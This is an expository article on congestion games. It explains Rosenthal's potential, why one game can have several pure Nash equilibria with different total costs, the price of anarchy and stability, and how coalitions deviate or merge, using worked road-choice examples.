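# Multiple Nash equilibria in congestion games and the analysis of coalitional deviations

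## What is a congestion game, and why does it always have a pure equilibrium?

A congestion game models people, firms or machines sharing resources, where the cost of using a resource depends on how many users it has. The standard example is drivers choosing among roads, but the model also fits data packets on communication links and animals spreading out over feeding grounds. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973) and proved that each has at least one pure equilibrium, in which every player settles on one definite choice. Many of these games have several such equilibria, which complicates the decision for players considering acting together, because their gain depends on which equilibrium follows.

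### Players, resources and costs

A congestion game has a finite set of players and a finite set of resources. Each player chooses from a list of strategies, and each strategy is a set of resources, such as the stretches of road that make up a driver's route. A profile assigns one strategy to each player. The load of a resource in a profile is the number of players whose chosen strategies contain it.

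Each resource has a cost function c, where c(x) is the cost to each user when the load is x. A player's cost is the sum of these costs over the resources in her strategy. The total cost of a profile is the sum of all players' costs, so a resource with load x contributes x times c(x). Papers on traffic often call cost "latency" or "delay" and total cost "social cost".

A resource's cost depends only on how many players use it, not on who they are. Most authors also assume that this cost never falls as the load grows. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Congestion Games* (2025) treat this as a reasonable assumption, not as part of the definition, because it can fail. For example, people may prefer a bar that has other people in it.

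Two drivers travel between the same two towns, and each can choose one of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes with one car on it and 20 with two. Road B takes 15 minutes with one car and 30 with two. If both drivers take A, each spends 20 minutes, and either could cut that to 15 by moving to B. If both take B, either could cut 30 minutes to 10 by moving to A. If they split up, neither gains by switching, because the driver on A spends 10 minutes and would spend 30 on B, while the driver on B spends 15 and would spend 20 on A.

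That last situation is a pure Nash equilibrium (pure equilibrium for short), a profile from which no player can lower her own cost by switching alone. "Pure" means that nobody randomises. Many games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, the loser always wants to turn her coin over. By Rosenthal's theorem, every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, however many players and resources there are.

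### Rosenthal's potential

The proof attaches a single number to each profile. For each resource, add up the costs c(1), c(2) and so on up to its current load, then sum the results over all resources:

Φ = sum over all resources of [ c(1) + c(2) + … + c(load) ]

This is Rosenthal's potential. An unused resource contributes nothing. In the two-road example the numbers, in minutes, are as follows.

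| Profile | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| 1 on A, 2 on B | 10 | 15 | 25 | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| 1 on B, 2 on A | 15 | 10 | 25 | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| Both on B | 30 | 30 | 60 | 15 + 30 = 45 |

When driver 2 leaves A for B in the first row, her cost falls from 20 to 15 and the potential falls from 30 to 25. Both fall by 5 because the potential is built to change by the same amount as the cost of any single driver who switches.

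Suppose one player switches while all the others stay where they are. Resources that belong to neither her old strategy nor her new one keep their load, and so do resources that belong to both, so these change neither the potential nor her cost. On a resource that she leaves, the load falls from x to x − 1. The potential loses its last term there, c(x), which is exactly what she was paying. On a resource that she joins, the load rises from x to x + 1, and the potential gains the term c(x + 1), which is exactly what she now pays. Altogether:

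change in Φ = (sum of c(x + 1) over resources joined) − (sum of c(x) over resources left) = change in her cost

Nothing in this argument needs costs to rise with load, so the result covers the bar as well as the road.

Suppose the players switch one at a time, each only when the switch lowers her own cost. Every such switch lowers the potential, so no profile can occur twice. Since there are finitely many profiles, the switching must stop, and it stops at a profile where no single player can improve, which is a pure equilibrium. By the same identity, the pure equilibria are exactly the local minima of the potential, the profiles where no single switch lowers it, and a game can have several. If all costs are whole minutes, each switch lowers the potential by at least one minute, which limits the number of switches. Starting with both drivers on B, there can be at most 45 − 25 = 20 switches,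 though one is enough.

In games outside this class, improving moves may never reach a pure equilibrium, even when one exists. The University of Edinburgh slides give an example with two players who have three strategies each. Four of the nine profiles form a game of matching pennies, and another profile is an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the others. Players who start at one of the four and always switch to their best reply cycle through those four forever. Such cycles cannot occur in congestion games, because these games have an exact potential. Conversely, *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) cites a result of Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley that every finite game with an exact potential has the same structure as some congestion game.

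### The potential is not the total cost

Wolitzky (2022), in *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games*, describes the potential as what the total delay would be if drivers joined each road one after another and each were slowed only by those already there. The first driver's delay would be c(1), the second's would be c(2), and later arrivals would not add to anyone's delay. In the real total, every driver on a road experiences the delay at full load, so the potential does not measure how well the players are doing as a whole.

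The potential and the total travel time can move in opposite directions. Suppose road A stays as it was, but B is replaced by a highway that takes 21 minutes however many cars are on it. If the drivers split up, their total travel time is 10 + 21 = 31 minutes. But the driver on the highway can save a minute by moving to A, where both drivers then spend 20 minutes. Her move lowers the potential by the minute she saves, from 31 to 30. It raises the total travel time from 31 to 40, because it adds 10 minutes to the other driver's trip, which she has no reason to consider. Having both drivers on A is the only pure equilibrium of this game and minimizes the potential, but the total travel time is lowest when they split up.

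When costs never fall with load, however, the potential is at most the total cost. When each cost function also has the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative, Wolitzky shows that the potential is at least half the total cost. The profile with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, and its total cost is then at most twice its potential. Its potential is no higher than that of the profile with the lowest total cost, which is at most the minimum total cost. This equilibrium therefore has a total cost of at most twice the minimum, but the argument does not bound the total cost of other equilibria.

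### Costs or rewards

Some papers model players as minimizing costs, and others as maximizing rewards. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) does both, and uses costs for its congestion games only to match earlier work. *Cooperate or Compete* (Sultana and Kavitha, 2024), which studies groups of players that cooperate, describes congestion as a loss of reward.

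Subtracting a cost from a fixed value for completing the task turns it into a reward. If each trip is worth 30 minutes to the driver who makes it, a cost of 10 becomes a reward of 20. The potential changes sign, its local minima become local maxima, and the equilibria stay the same. Differences between outcomes keep their size, but ratios change. In the first example, the total cost is 40 with both drivers on A and 25 when they split, a ratio of 1.6. The total rewards are 20 and 35, a ratio of 1.75, and a different value for the trip would give another ratio. A claim that one outcome is "twice as good" as another therefore means little unless the reader knows which convention it uses.

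It is also easy to get the sign wrong. The University of Edinburgh slides define players by their costs, but their short existence proof picks the profile with the highest potential when it should pick the one with the lowest.

### Singleton games, and where the theorem stops

The two-road game is a singleton game, in which every strategy consists of exactly one resource. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, use singleton games with identical resources to model decentralised systems whose members have to spread out. Equilibrium is easy to check in a singleton game because we only have to compare each player's current cost with c(x + 1) on each other resource open to her. In a general congestion game, a strategy may contain many resources. Two drivers can share a bridge and then take different roads, and one driver's switch can change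 the load on a dozen stretches of road. Rosenthal's proof covers both singleton and general congestion games.

*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) gives a singleton example from biology. An experimenter fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank, and on average the fish divided between the ends in proportion to the food supply, so no fish could eat faster by changing sides.

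Milchtaich studies games in which players value the same resource differently. These games generally have no potential, because there is no common term c(x) to add or remove. His example has two players and three resources. Player 1 likes resource 1 best if she has it to herself, then resource 2, then resource 3, and likes a shared resource 1 least. Player 2 likes resource 2 best if she has it to herself, then resource 1, then resource 3, and likes a shared resource 2 least. Suppose player 1 starts on resource 3 and player 2 on resource 2. Player 1 moves to 2, so player 2 moves to 3. Player 1 then moves to the empty resource 1, player 2 joins her there, player 1 moves to 3, and player 2 returns to the empty resource 2. Each of these six moves improves the mover's payoff, yet the players end where they began. The game still has a pure equilibrium, with each player alone on her favourite resource.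 Milchtaich proves that singleton games of this sort always have one as long as payoffs never rise with load, but the proof needs a different method because improving moves can cycle.

The guarantee of a pure equilibrium also requires players to have equal weight, meaning that each adds the same amount to congestion. Cominetti and colleagues explain that if a truck adds more than a car, an equilibrium is generally guaranteed only when players may randomise. But if the cost functions have the form ax + b, a potential exists whatever the weights, so a pure equilibrium does too.

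### Games with a continuum of players

All the games so far are atomic, meaning that they have finitely many players and each one noticeably affects the load. John Wardrop's older model of road traffic, from 1952, is nonatomic. It treats traffic as a continuous flow in which each driver has a negligible effect on the load. In equilibrium, every route in use is at least as fast as any alternative.

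The two models differ in how a driver evaluates a switch to the other road. In an atomic game, she compares her present cost with c(x + 1), the other road's cost after she joins it. In a nonatomic game, she compares it with c(x), because her arrival has no effect on the cost. Drivers' costs can therefore differ in an atomic equilibrium. In the original two-road example, one driver spends 10 minutes and the other 15, but the slower driver has no reason to switch because joining road A would slow it down too much. If two units of continuous traffic use the same roads, with costs 10x and 15x, travel times must be equal in equilibrium, so 1.2 units take A, 0.8 take B, and everyone spends 12 minutes.

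Slack also allows an atomic game to have several equilibria. The nonatomic potential replaces the sum c(1) + c(2) + … with an integral of c from zero to the load. When costs never fall with load, this potential is convex, so every local minimum is global. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* that nonatomic equilibria are global minimisers of their potential, while atomic equilibria are only local optima. All equilibria of a nonatomic game have the same total cost, which *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026) treats as well known. Atomic games have no such guarantee. Wolitzky includes the word "unique" in brackets in his theorem on routing games with finitely many drivers, but this is too strong, because the two-road example already has two pure equilibria, one for each way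 of assigning the drivers to the roads.

When ten drivers choose between two identical roads that slow down as they fill, every five-five split is a pure equilibrium, and there are 252 ways to choose who goes where. The nonatomic version has one equilibrium, with half the traffic on each road. Cominetti and colleagues prove that as the number of players grows and each player's weight shrinks, the loads in any sequence of atomic equilibria approach those of nonatomic equilibria. With only a few players of noticeable size, the roads can still have different delays at equilibrium. In a singleton game where everyone can use every road, this difference can be as large as the delay that one more car adds to the faster road.

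## Why can one game have several equilibria with different total costs?

A game can have several pure equilibria for different reasons. The equilibria may differ only in which player uses which resource. A player may be indifferent between two resources, so that two different loads are both stable. Or the game may have two quite separate arrangements, and any player who deviated alone from either would be worse off.

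### Players trading places

If a third driver joins the first pair of roads, where each car adds 10 minutes to road A and 15 minutes to road B, the only stable split is two drivers on A and one on B. The trip then takes 20 minutes on A and 15 on B, and anyone who switched would spend 30. With all three on A, any of them could cut 30 minutes to 15 by switching to B. With one on A, either driver on B could cut 30 to 20, and with nobody on A, any driver could cut 45 to 10.

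The loads are therefore fixed, and so is the total of 55 minutes. But the game has three equilibria, because any of the three drivers can be the one on B. Suppose two drivers are considering pooling their travel time. Together they spend 40 minutes if the third driver takes road B and 35 if one of them does. A coalition's share of the total cost can therefore vary between equilibria even when the total is the same in all of them.

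When all players have the same strategies to choose from, renaming the players turns any equilibrium into another with the same loads and the same total cost. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, treat all such renamings as one family. When players differ, renaming them may not produce an equilibrium. Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad (2011), in *Nash equilibria in nonsymmetric singleton congestion games with exact partition*, work through a game with six players who each have their own ranking of three resources. Every equilibrium puts three players on resource a, one on b and two on c, but only eight of the 60 ways to assign players to those places are equilibria. Player 3 is on a in all eight, while players 5 and 6 can each be on any of the three resources.

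### Ties

Suppose that road A takes 1 minute for a driver who has it to herself and 2 minutes each for two drivers, while road B always takes 2 minutes. If both drivers take A, each spends 2 minutes and would also spend 2 on B, so neither gains by switching. The total is 4. If they split up, the driver on A spends 1 minute and the driver on B spends 2. The driver on B would still spend 2 if she joined A, so this is an equilibrium as well, with a total of 3. (Both drivers on B is not an equilibrium, because either could move to the empty road A.)

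The total costs differ because one driver is indifferent between A and B. When both drivers are on A, either could move to B and save the other a minute, but she has no reason to, because her own travel time would stay the same. The potential is 1 + 2 = 3 in both cases.

In singleton games where every car can use every road and costs never fall with load, equilibria can have different total costs only if there are ties. Suppose such a game has two equilibria with different loads. Then some road r has more cars in the second equilibrium than in the first, and some road s has fewer. Let x and y be the numbers of cars on r and s in the first equilibrium.

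- In the first equilibrium, a driver on s does not gain by moving to r, so c_s(y) ≤ c_r(x + 1).
- In the second, r has at least x + 1 cars, and s would have at most y cars after one more joined. A driver on r does not gain by moving to s, so c_r(x + 1) ≤ c_s(y).

The two costs must be equal, so the driver on s was indifferent all along. Bilò and colleagues prove a related fact, that all pure equilibria of a game in this class have the same potential.

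A small change in travel time breaks ties of this kind. If B takes 1.9 minutes, only the split is an equilibrium, and if it takes 2.1, only the profile with both drivers on A is. The earlier highway example is nearly the same game with times multiplied by ten. The highway took 21 minutes, and at exactly 20 the split would have been an equilibrium too. But ties arise easily when costs are whole numbers or resources are identical.

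### Separate minima of the potential

Now suppose two players each choose resource A or resource B. A resource costs nothing to a player who uses it alone and 10 to each player if they share it. Player 1 also has a private cost of 1 for choosing A and 3 for choosing B, while player 2 has a private cost of 3 for A and 1 for B. Each private cost can be treated as the cost of an extra resource that only that player can use, so this is still a congestion game with a potential.

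| Profile | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on A, 2 on B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 on B, 2 on A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Both on A | 11 | 13 | 24 | 14 |
| Both on B | 13 | 11 | 24 | 14 |

The first two profiles are both strict equilibria, meaning that a player who switches alone ends up worse off. In the equilibrium with total cost 6, each player is on the resource that suits her less. If one player switched first, her cost would rise from 3 to 11 until the other switched too. The potential would rise from 6 to 14 after the first switch, then fall to 2 after the second.

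Changing a few of the costs by a minute does not disturb either equilibrium. The gap between their total costs can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the private cost of 3 becomes 100 and the cost of sharing becomes 1,000, the two equilibria have total costs of 2 and 200. More generally, Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden point out in *Weighted Congestion Games* that an equilibrium's total cost can be arbitrarily far above the minimum. Restricting the cost functions keeps it within bounds.

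### A three-player game with totals of 6 and 15

The gap between equilibria can be large even when costs have no sudden jump. In the next game, the cost of a resource to each user equals its load, the number of players using it. There are three players and six resources, h1 to h3 and g1 to g3. Player i has a short option, {h_i, g_i}, and a long option, {h_(i+1), g_(i−1), g_(i+1)}, where the indices run in a circle so that 1 follows 3.

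| Player | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1, g1 | h2, g3, g2 |
| 2 | h2, g2 | h3, g1, g3 |
| 3 | h3, g3 | h1, g2, g1 |

If everyone takes the short option, each resource has one user and each player's cost is 1 + 1 = 2. The total cost and the potential are both 6. A player who switched to her long option would share each of three resources with one other player, which would raise her cost to 6, so this outcome is a strict equilibrium.

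If everyone takes the long option, each h has one user and each g has two. Each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, for a total of 15. The potential is 3 × 1 for the h resources plus 3 × (1 + 2) for the g resources, or 12. If player 1 switches to her short option, she joins player 3 on h1 and both other players on g1, so her cost is still 2 + 3 = 5. The profile in which everyone takes the long option is therefore also an equilibrium. Switching together would lower each player's cost by 3, but a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player switching alone.

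The costly equilibrium depends on a tie, since a player who switches alone to her short option still has a cost of 5. If player 1 makes this switch, player 3's cost rises to 6, and she can cut it to 4 by taking her own short option. Player 2 then follows, which brings the total cost to 6. The gap between the two equilibria's total costs hardly depends on the tie. If we add a fixed cost of 0.1 to every short option, a player who switches alone from the costly equilibrium has a cost of 5.1 instead of 5. Both equilibria are then strict, with total costs of 6.3 and 15.

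This game is from *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005), with the letters h and g swapped. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias built a version for every number of players from three upwards. They chose it because no game with cost functions of this kind has a higher price of anarchy.

### Price of anarchy and price of stability

The price of anarchy and the price of stability are standard ratios for comparing equilibria with the best outcome the players could achieve under central direction. The price of anarchy of a game is the total cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any profile. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. For a class of games, each term means the supremum of the ratio over all games in the class.

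| Game | Equilibrium totals | Lowest total | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road B always takes 2 minutes | 3 and 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Private costs of 1 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Three players, six resources | 6 and 15 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Road A and the 21-minute highway | 40 | 31 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Most of the exact results concern affine cost functions, which have the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative. The price of anarchy for these functions is 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias and, independently, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved this in 2005 by adding up the conditions that no player gains from switching. With only two players, the bound falls to 2. The private-cost game has a price of anarchy above 5/2 because the costs of its shared resources do not meet these conditions on a and b. A cost of 0 for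 one user and 10 for two is 10x − 10, which has a negative b.

The price of stability for affine costs is 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (2005), constructed games whose price of stability approaches this value and showed that no game exceeds 1.6. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (2006), then lowered the upper bound to 1 + 1/√3.

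Neither number directly measures the spread between equilibria, which is the worst equilibrium's total cost divided by the best one's, but the price of anarchy bounds it from above. The best equilibrium costs at least as much as the best profile, so in any affine game the worst equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times as much as the best equilibrium. The three-player game reaches this bound because its best profile is an equilibrium.

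The two extremes, 2.5 and 1.577, come from different games, so dividing one by the other does not give the typical spread within a game. In the game that gives 1.577, each player has one strategy that is best whatever the others do, so there is a single equilibrium and no spread. The highway example is similar on a smaller scale, because selfish driving wastes time but the outcome is predictable.

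Caragiannis and colleagues show that in singleton games with affine costs, where different players may have access to different resources, the price of anarchy still comes arbitrarily close to 5/2, but the price of stability is only 4/3. A singleton game with a price of anarchy near 5/2 therefore also has an equilibrium that costs at most 4/3 of the minimum, so its worst equilibrium costs at least nearly 1.9 times as much as its best. If every player can use every resource, the price of anarchy falls to 4/3, a bound the paper credits to earlier work. The two-road game with totals of 3 and 4 attains this bound.

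The gap in total cost between the best and worst equilibria can widen as cost functions get steeper. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, report that when costs are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients and players have equal weight, the price of stability is at most d + 1. The price of anarchy grows roughly as (d/ln d)^d. For large d, some games therefore have equilibria whose total costs differ by an enormous factor.

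These bounds all apply to the total cost over all players, but a coalition cares about its own members' costs. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also measured outcomes by the cost of the worst-off player. By that measure, an equilibrium of an affine game with N players can be worse than the best profile by a factor that grows like √N. A small group therefore can't assume that its own cost at equilibrium is within a factor of 5/2 of its cost in the best profile.

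### Why a continuum of drivers has only one equilibrium cost

In nonatomic games whose costs are continuous and never fall with load, all equilibria have the same total cost. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, note that the price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal in these games. For affine costs, both are 4/3. They also restate an inequality from Beckmann, McGuire and Winston, and applying it twice shows why the equilibrium cost is unique.

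Let f and g be two equilibria of the same nonatomic game, with f_e and g_e the amounts of traffic on resource e. In f, all traffic is on the cheapest routes available at the current costs. If we freeze the costs at their levels in f, no other way of routing the same traffic can be cheaper, and g is one such way:

Σ c_e(f_e) · f_e ≤ Σ c_e(f_e) · g_e

The same holds with f and g exchanged. Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

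Σ [c_e(f_e) − c_e(g_e)] · [f_e − g_e] ≤ 0

Costs never fall with load, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term in the sum is negative. Every term must then be zero, so each resource has the same cost in f as in g, and so does each route. Each driver takes a lowest-cost route in both equilibria, so the total costs are equal. The loads may still differ. If two roads both take 2 minutes regardless of traffic, any division of drivers between them is an equilibrium, and every driver's trip takes 2 minutes.

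The argument fails for atomic players because the extra 1 in c(x + 1) prevents the terms from cancelling. It also requires continuous cost functions, since a negligible driver can treat a road's cost as fixed only if the cost does not jump when she arrives.

In the earlier example, road A takes as many minutes as it has units of traffic, and road B always takes 2. If the two units of traffic are continuous, A is faster as long as any traffic remains on B, so all of it ends up on A and the total cost is 4. The equilibrium with a total cost of 3 existed only because the driver on B had to move as a whole unit, which would have raised A's time to 2 minutes and saved nothing.

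Suppose we replace each player in the private-cost game with one unit of traffic, and A and B have zero congestion cost up to one unit and a steep but continuous rise after that. In the bad arrangement, a tiny driver of the first type has a cost of 3 on B and would have a cost of 1 on A, since her arrival hardly changes the cost there. The barrier of 10 no longer keeps her from switching, so the bad arrangement is no longer an equilibrium.

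Games with divisible atomic traffic lie between these two models. A few large players each control a flow that they can split over several routes, as a haulage firm does with its lorries. Such games can again have several equilibria, as shown in *Equilibria of atomic flow games are not unique* (Bhaskar, Fleischer, Hoy and Huang, 2009), which Huang (2013) cites in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*. A firm counts the delay that one more lorry causes to its own other lorries, so a firm with many lorries on a road and a firm with few assign different costs to that road. The proof above does not apply here because it needs one common cost per resource.

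This matters for coalitions because Huang models a coalition as a single player who controls all its members' traffic. When small drivers start with a unique equilibrium cost, that cost may no longer be unique after they form coalitions.

### The starting point and the order of moves

If players reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time, each only when she gains, then the equilibrium they reach depends on where they start and who moves first. In the private-cost game, suppose both players start on A, where player 1's cost is 11 and player 2's is 13. Whoever moves first switches to B, and the total cost is then 2 if player 2 moved and 6 if player 1 did. In either case the switch is her best move, and afterwards neither player can gain by switching. Players who start in either equilibrium stay there.

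In the three-player game with totals of 6 and 15, by contrast, seven of the eight profiles either are the equilibrium with a total of 6 or lead to it through any sequence of improving moves. Players remain at 15 only if they all start on their long options. The price of anarchy is still 2.5, because it does not depend on how many starting profiles lead to the worst equilibrium. Predicting which equilibrium the players will reach requires knowing where they start, which the game does not specify.

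Feldman, Snappir and Tamir (2020), in *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics*, study how much the order of moves matters. They assume that each player who moves switches to her best reply, and that a "deviator rule" picks who moves next. For each starting point, they divide the cost of the worst equilibrium that a rule can lead to by the cost of the best one that any order of moves could reach. The largest such ratio over all starting points lies between 1 and the price of anarchy.

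One of their applications is to network formation games, where the users of a link split its fixed cost equally, so that company makes a link cheaper. If all players have the same start and destination, always picking the player whose best reply is the cheapest path leads to the best reachable equilibrium. Always picking the player who currently pays most can lead to one that costs n times as much, where n is the number of players. The second rule sounds at least as sensible as the first. (In the private-cost game it happens to work well, since from either shared resource it picks the player whose move leads to the total of 2.)

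Their results are less encouraging for jobs that choose among m identical machines, where they measure an outcome by the load on the busiest machine. They consider local rules, in which the choice between two players depends only on those two players' own situations. No local rule guarantees anything better than the price of anarchy, which is 2m/(m + 1) here.

A good starting point can help more. For singleton games with affine costs, Caragiannis and colleagues let the players start from any profile and always choose the next player to move from the most expensive resource that someone wants to leave. The resulting equilibrium costs at most 4/3 as much as the starting profile. If the players start at the cheapest profile, they therefore reach an equilibrium that costs at most a third more, but someone has to put them there and control the order of moves.

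### Picking the equilibrium with the lowest potential

Another way to choose one equilibrium is to take the one with the lowest potential. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues call this an equilibrium refinement, a rule that narrows the set of equilibria. It is also the main tool for proving bounds on the price of stability. For affine costs, the bound of 1.577 applies to this equilibrium in particular and improves on the factor of two in Wolitzky's argument.

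The rule selects the total cost of 2 in the private-cost game and the total cost of 6 in the three-player game. It does not distinguish between the totals of 3 and 4 in the two-road game, because all the equilibria there have a potential of 3. The result of Bilò and colleagues implies the same for every singleton game in which everyone can use every resource and costs never fall as load increases.

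It can also select the worse equilibrium. Suppose the private-cost game is changed so that player 1 must cross a bridge to use A and player 2 must cross the same bridge to use B, which replaces their private costs of 1. The bridge is free if one player crosses it and costs each player 5 if both do. Player 1 still has a private cost of 3 on B, as does player 2 on A, and sharing A or B still costs each player 10.

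| Profile | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on A, 2 on B (both cross the bridge) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| 1 on B, 2 on A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Both on A | 10 | 13 | 23 | 13 |
| Both on B | 13 | 10 | 23 | 13 |

Again there are two strict equilibria. The one with a total cost of 10 has the lowest potential, although both players would be better off in the other. The potential is calculated as if the first user of the bridge crossed at no cost, but both users incur a cost of 5.

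Finding the lowest potential may also be hard. Bilò and colleagues show that when costs never fall with load, the problem is easy if each strategy is a single resource. It becomes NP-hard once strategies may contain three resources, or two if the players have different strategies to choose from, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Some games whose strategies contain more resources are still tractable. For example, if all drivers travel between the same two points of a road network, a standard flow calculation finds the minimum. But if the drivers are already in a different equilibrium, none of them has a reason to change route alone.

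## What does it mean for a coalition to deviate?

To test for a Nash equilibrium, we change one player's strategy and hold all the others fixed. A coalition is a group of players who choose their strategies jointly. To test whether a coalition would deviate, we also have to decide what outsiders do after it deviates, and whether every member must gain or a gain for the group as a whole is enough.

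Suppose three drivers can each take road A or a highway. Road A takes 10 minutes for each car on it, so two cars spend 20 minutes each. The highway always takes 25 minutes. In equilibrium, two drivers take A and one takes the highway. Say drivers 1 and 2 are on A and consider moving driver 2 to the highway.

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Pair's total | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 20 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
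| Driver 2 moves, driver 3 stays | 10 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Driver 3 then moves to A | 20 | 25 | 45 | 20 |

If driver 3 stays where she is, the pair saves 5 minutes in total, but driver 2 is worse off. If driver 3 reacts, the pair loses 5 minutes. Whether the move counts as a gain therefore depends on whether we assume driver 3 reacts, and on whether we count the pair's total time or each driver's time.

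### Outsiders who stay put

Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium in 1959 as a strategy profile from which no coalition can deviate so that all its members gain while outsiders keep their strategies. A coalition can be any size from a single player to all the players, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The earlier three-player game has a Nash equilibrium with a total cost of 15 that is not strong, because all three players would save 3 by switching together.

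The highway equilibrium passes this test because drivers 1 and 2 could both improve on 20 minutes only if each had road A to herself, which is impossible. But if driver 1 can compensate driver 2, the pair has a reason to move as long as driver 3 stays put, since driver 1 would save 10 minutes and driver 2 would lose 5. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (Amar, 2026) uses separate tests for coalitions with and without compensation. The profiles that no coalition can improve on without compensation are exactly the strong equilibria. If members can compensate each other, a profile must meet a stricter condition, that no coalition can lower its members' total cost.

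Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020) vary Aumann's test in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*. They also count "weakly improving" moves, in which some members gain and none loses. They consider only single players, the coalition of all players, and the coalitions in a partition fixed in advance. A partition divides all the players into separate coalitions, some of which may have one member.

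In *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025) simulated a case in which every member of the coalition gains. Fifteen vehicles, ten of them autonomous, all take the shorter of two routes, and none of the autonomous ones would save time by switching alone. But the traffic light adapts to demand, and once two vehicles use the longer route, its green phase grows from 19 to 31 seconds, taking green time from the shorter route. If autonomous vehicles 1, 5 and 6 switch together, their trip times fall from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. Vehicle 0 stays on the shorter route, and its trip time rises from 27 to 77 seconds.

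Aumann's test does not consider any route changes that follow the coalition's deviation. Vehicle 0 can now cut its trip to 53 seconds by taking the longer route too, and after that one of the human drivers also gains by switching. In the simulation, the three original members still have shorter trips than before they deviated, at 57, 52 and 56 seconds. Passing the test does not guarantee this, as the highway example shows.

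The adaptive light also means that this example is not a congestion game, since the delay on one route depends on how many vehicles use the other. With a fixed light, Psarou and colleagues prove that the original equilibrium is strong. If any group switches to the empty longer route, the last member to drive through would have been at least as fast with nobody in front of her. So if she gains by switching with the group, she would also have gained by switching alone, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium.

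### A coalition that acts as one player

In a second model, everyone can react. The coalition becomes a single player who chooses all its members' strategies to minimise their total cost, while outsiders still choose their own. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games*, credit the model to Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis and to Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler, who had shipping firms and internet providers in mind.

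In the highway example, merging drivers 1 and 2 leaves only one set of equilibrium loads, with driver 3 always on A. The pair does best with one car on each road whatever driver 3 does. Compared with keeping both cars on A, this cuts the pair's total time from 40 minutes to 35 if she is on the highway, and from 60 to 45 if she is on A. Driver 3 therefore takes A, and the pair spends 45 minutes. Before the merger the pair spent 40 or 45 minutes, depending on which of the three drivers was on the highway, so merging removes the equilibrium that suited it best. The pair would like to promise to keep both cars on A, but if driver 3 believed this and took the highway, the pair would save 5 minutes by moving one car there too.

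The result also depends on what the coalition minimises. Lee and colleagues describe the coalitions of Fotakis and his co-authors as minimising the highest cost of any member, whereas those of Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky minimise the sum of their members' costs. If the pair minimises its longest trip, it no longer wants to send a car to the highway, because that would raise it from 20 to 25 minutes. Both members on A, with driver 3 on the highway, is then an equilibrium again.

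Both versions assume that members do as the coalition decides. In Lee and colleagues' model, members can talk but cannot make binding agreements. They stick to a plan if it gives them all the same expected cost, nobody gains by breaking it alone, and no other plan would help one member without hurting another. Drivers 1 and 2 could not keep to the plan in the second row of the table, because driver 2 would save 5 minutes by going back to A while driver 3 stayed on the highway.

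### Merging can leave no pure equilibrium

Rosenthal's guarantee of a pure equilibrium does not extend to coalitions. In an example from Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky, four drivers choose between two identical roads, A and B. Each driver's cost is 0 if she is alone on her road, 12 if two drivers share it, 16 if three do and 18 if all four do. When all four act separately, any two-two split is an equilibrium, because switching roads would raise a driver's cost from 12 to 16.

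Now drivers 1, 2 and 3 merge. Putting all three cars on one road is never their best choice, because it costs them at least 48. The table shows the other possibilities, with the coalition's total cost first and driver 4's cost second.

| Coalition's cars | Driver 4 on A | Driver 4 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Two on A, one on B | 32, 16 | 36, 12 |
| One on A, two on B | 36, 12 | 32, 16 |

The coalition wants two of its cars on driver 4's road, because its third car then has the other road to itself and incurs no cost. Driver 4 wants to share a road with only one of the coalition's cars. In every cell one side wants to switch, as in matching pennies, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

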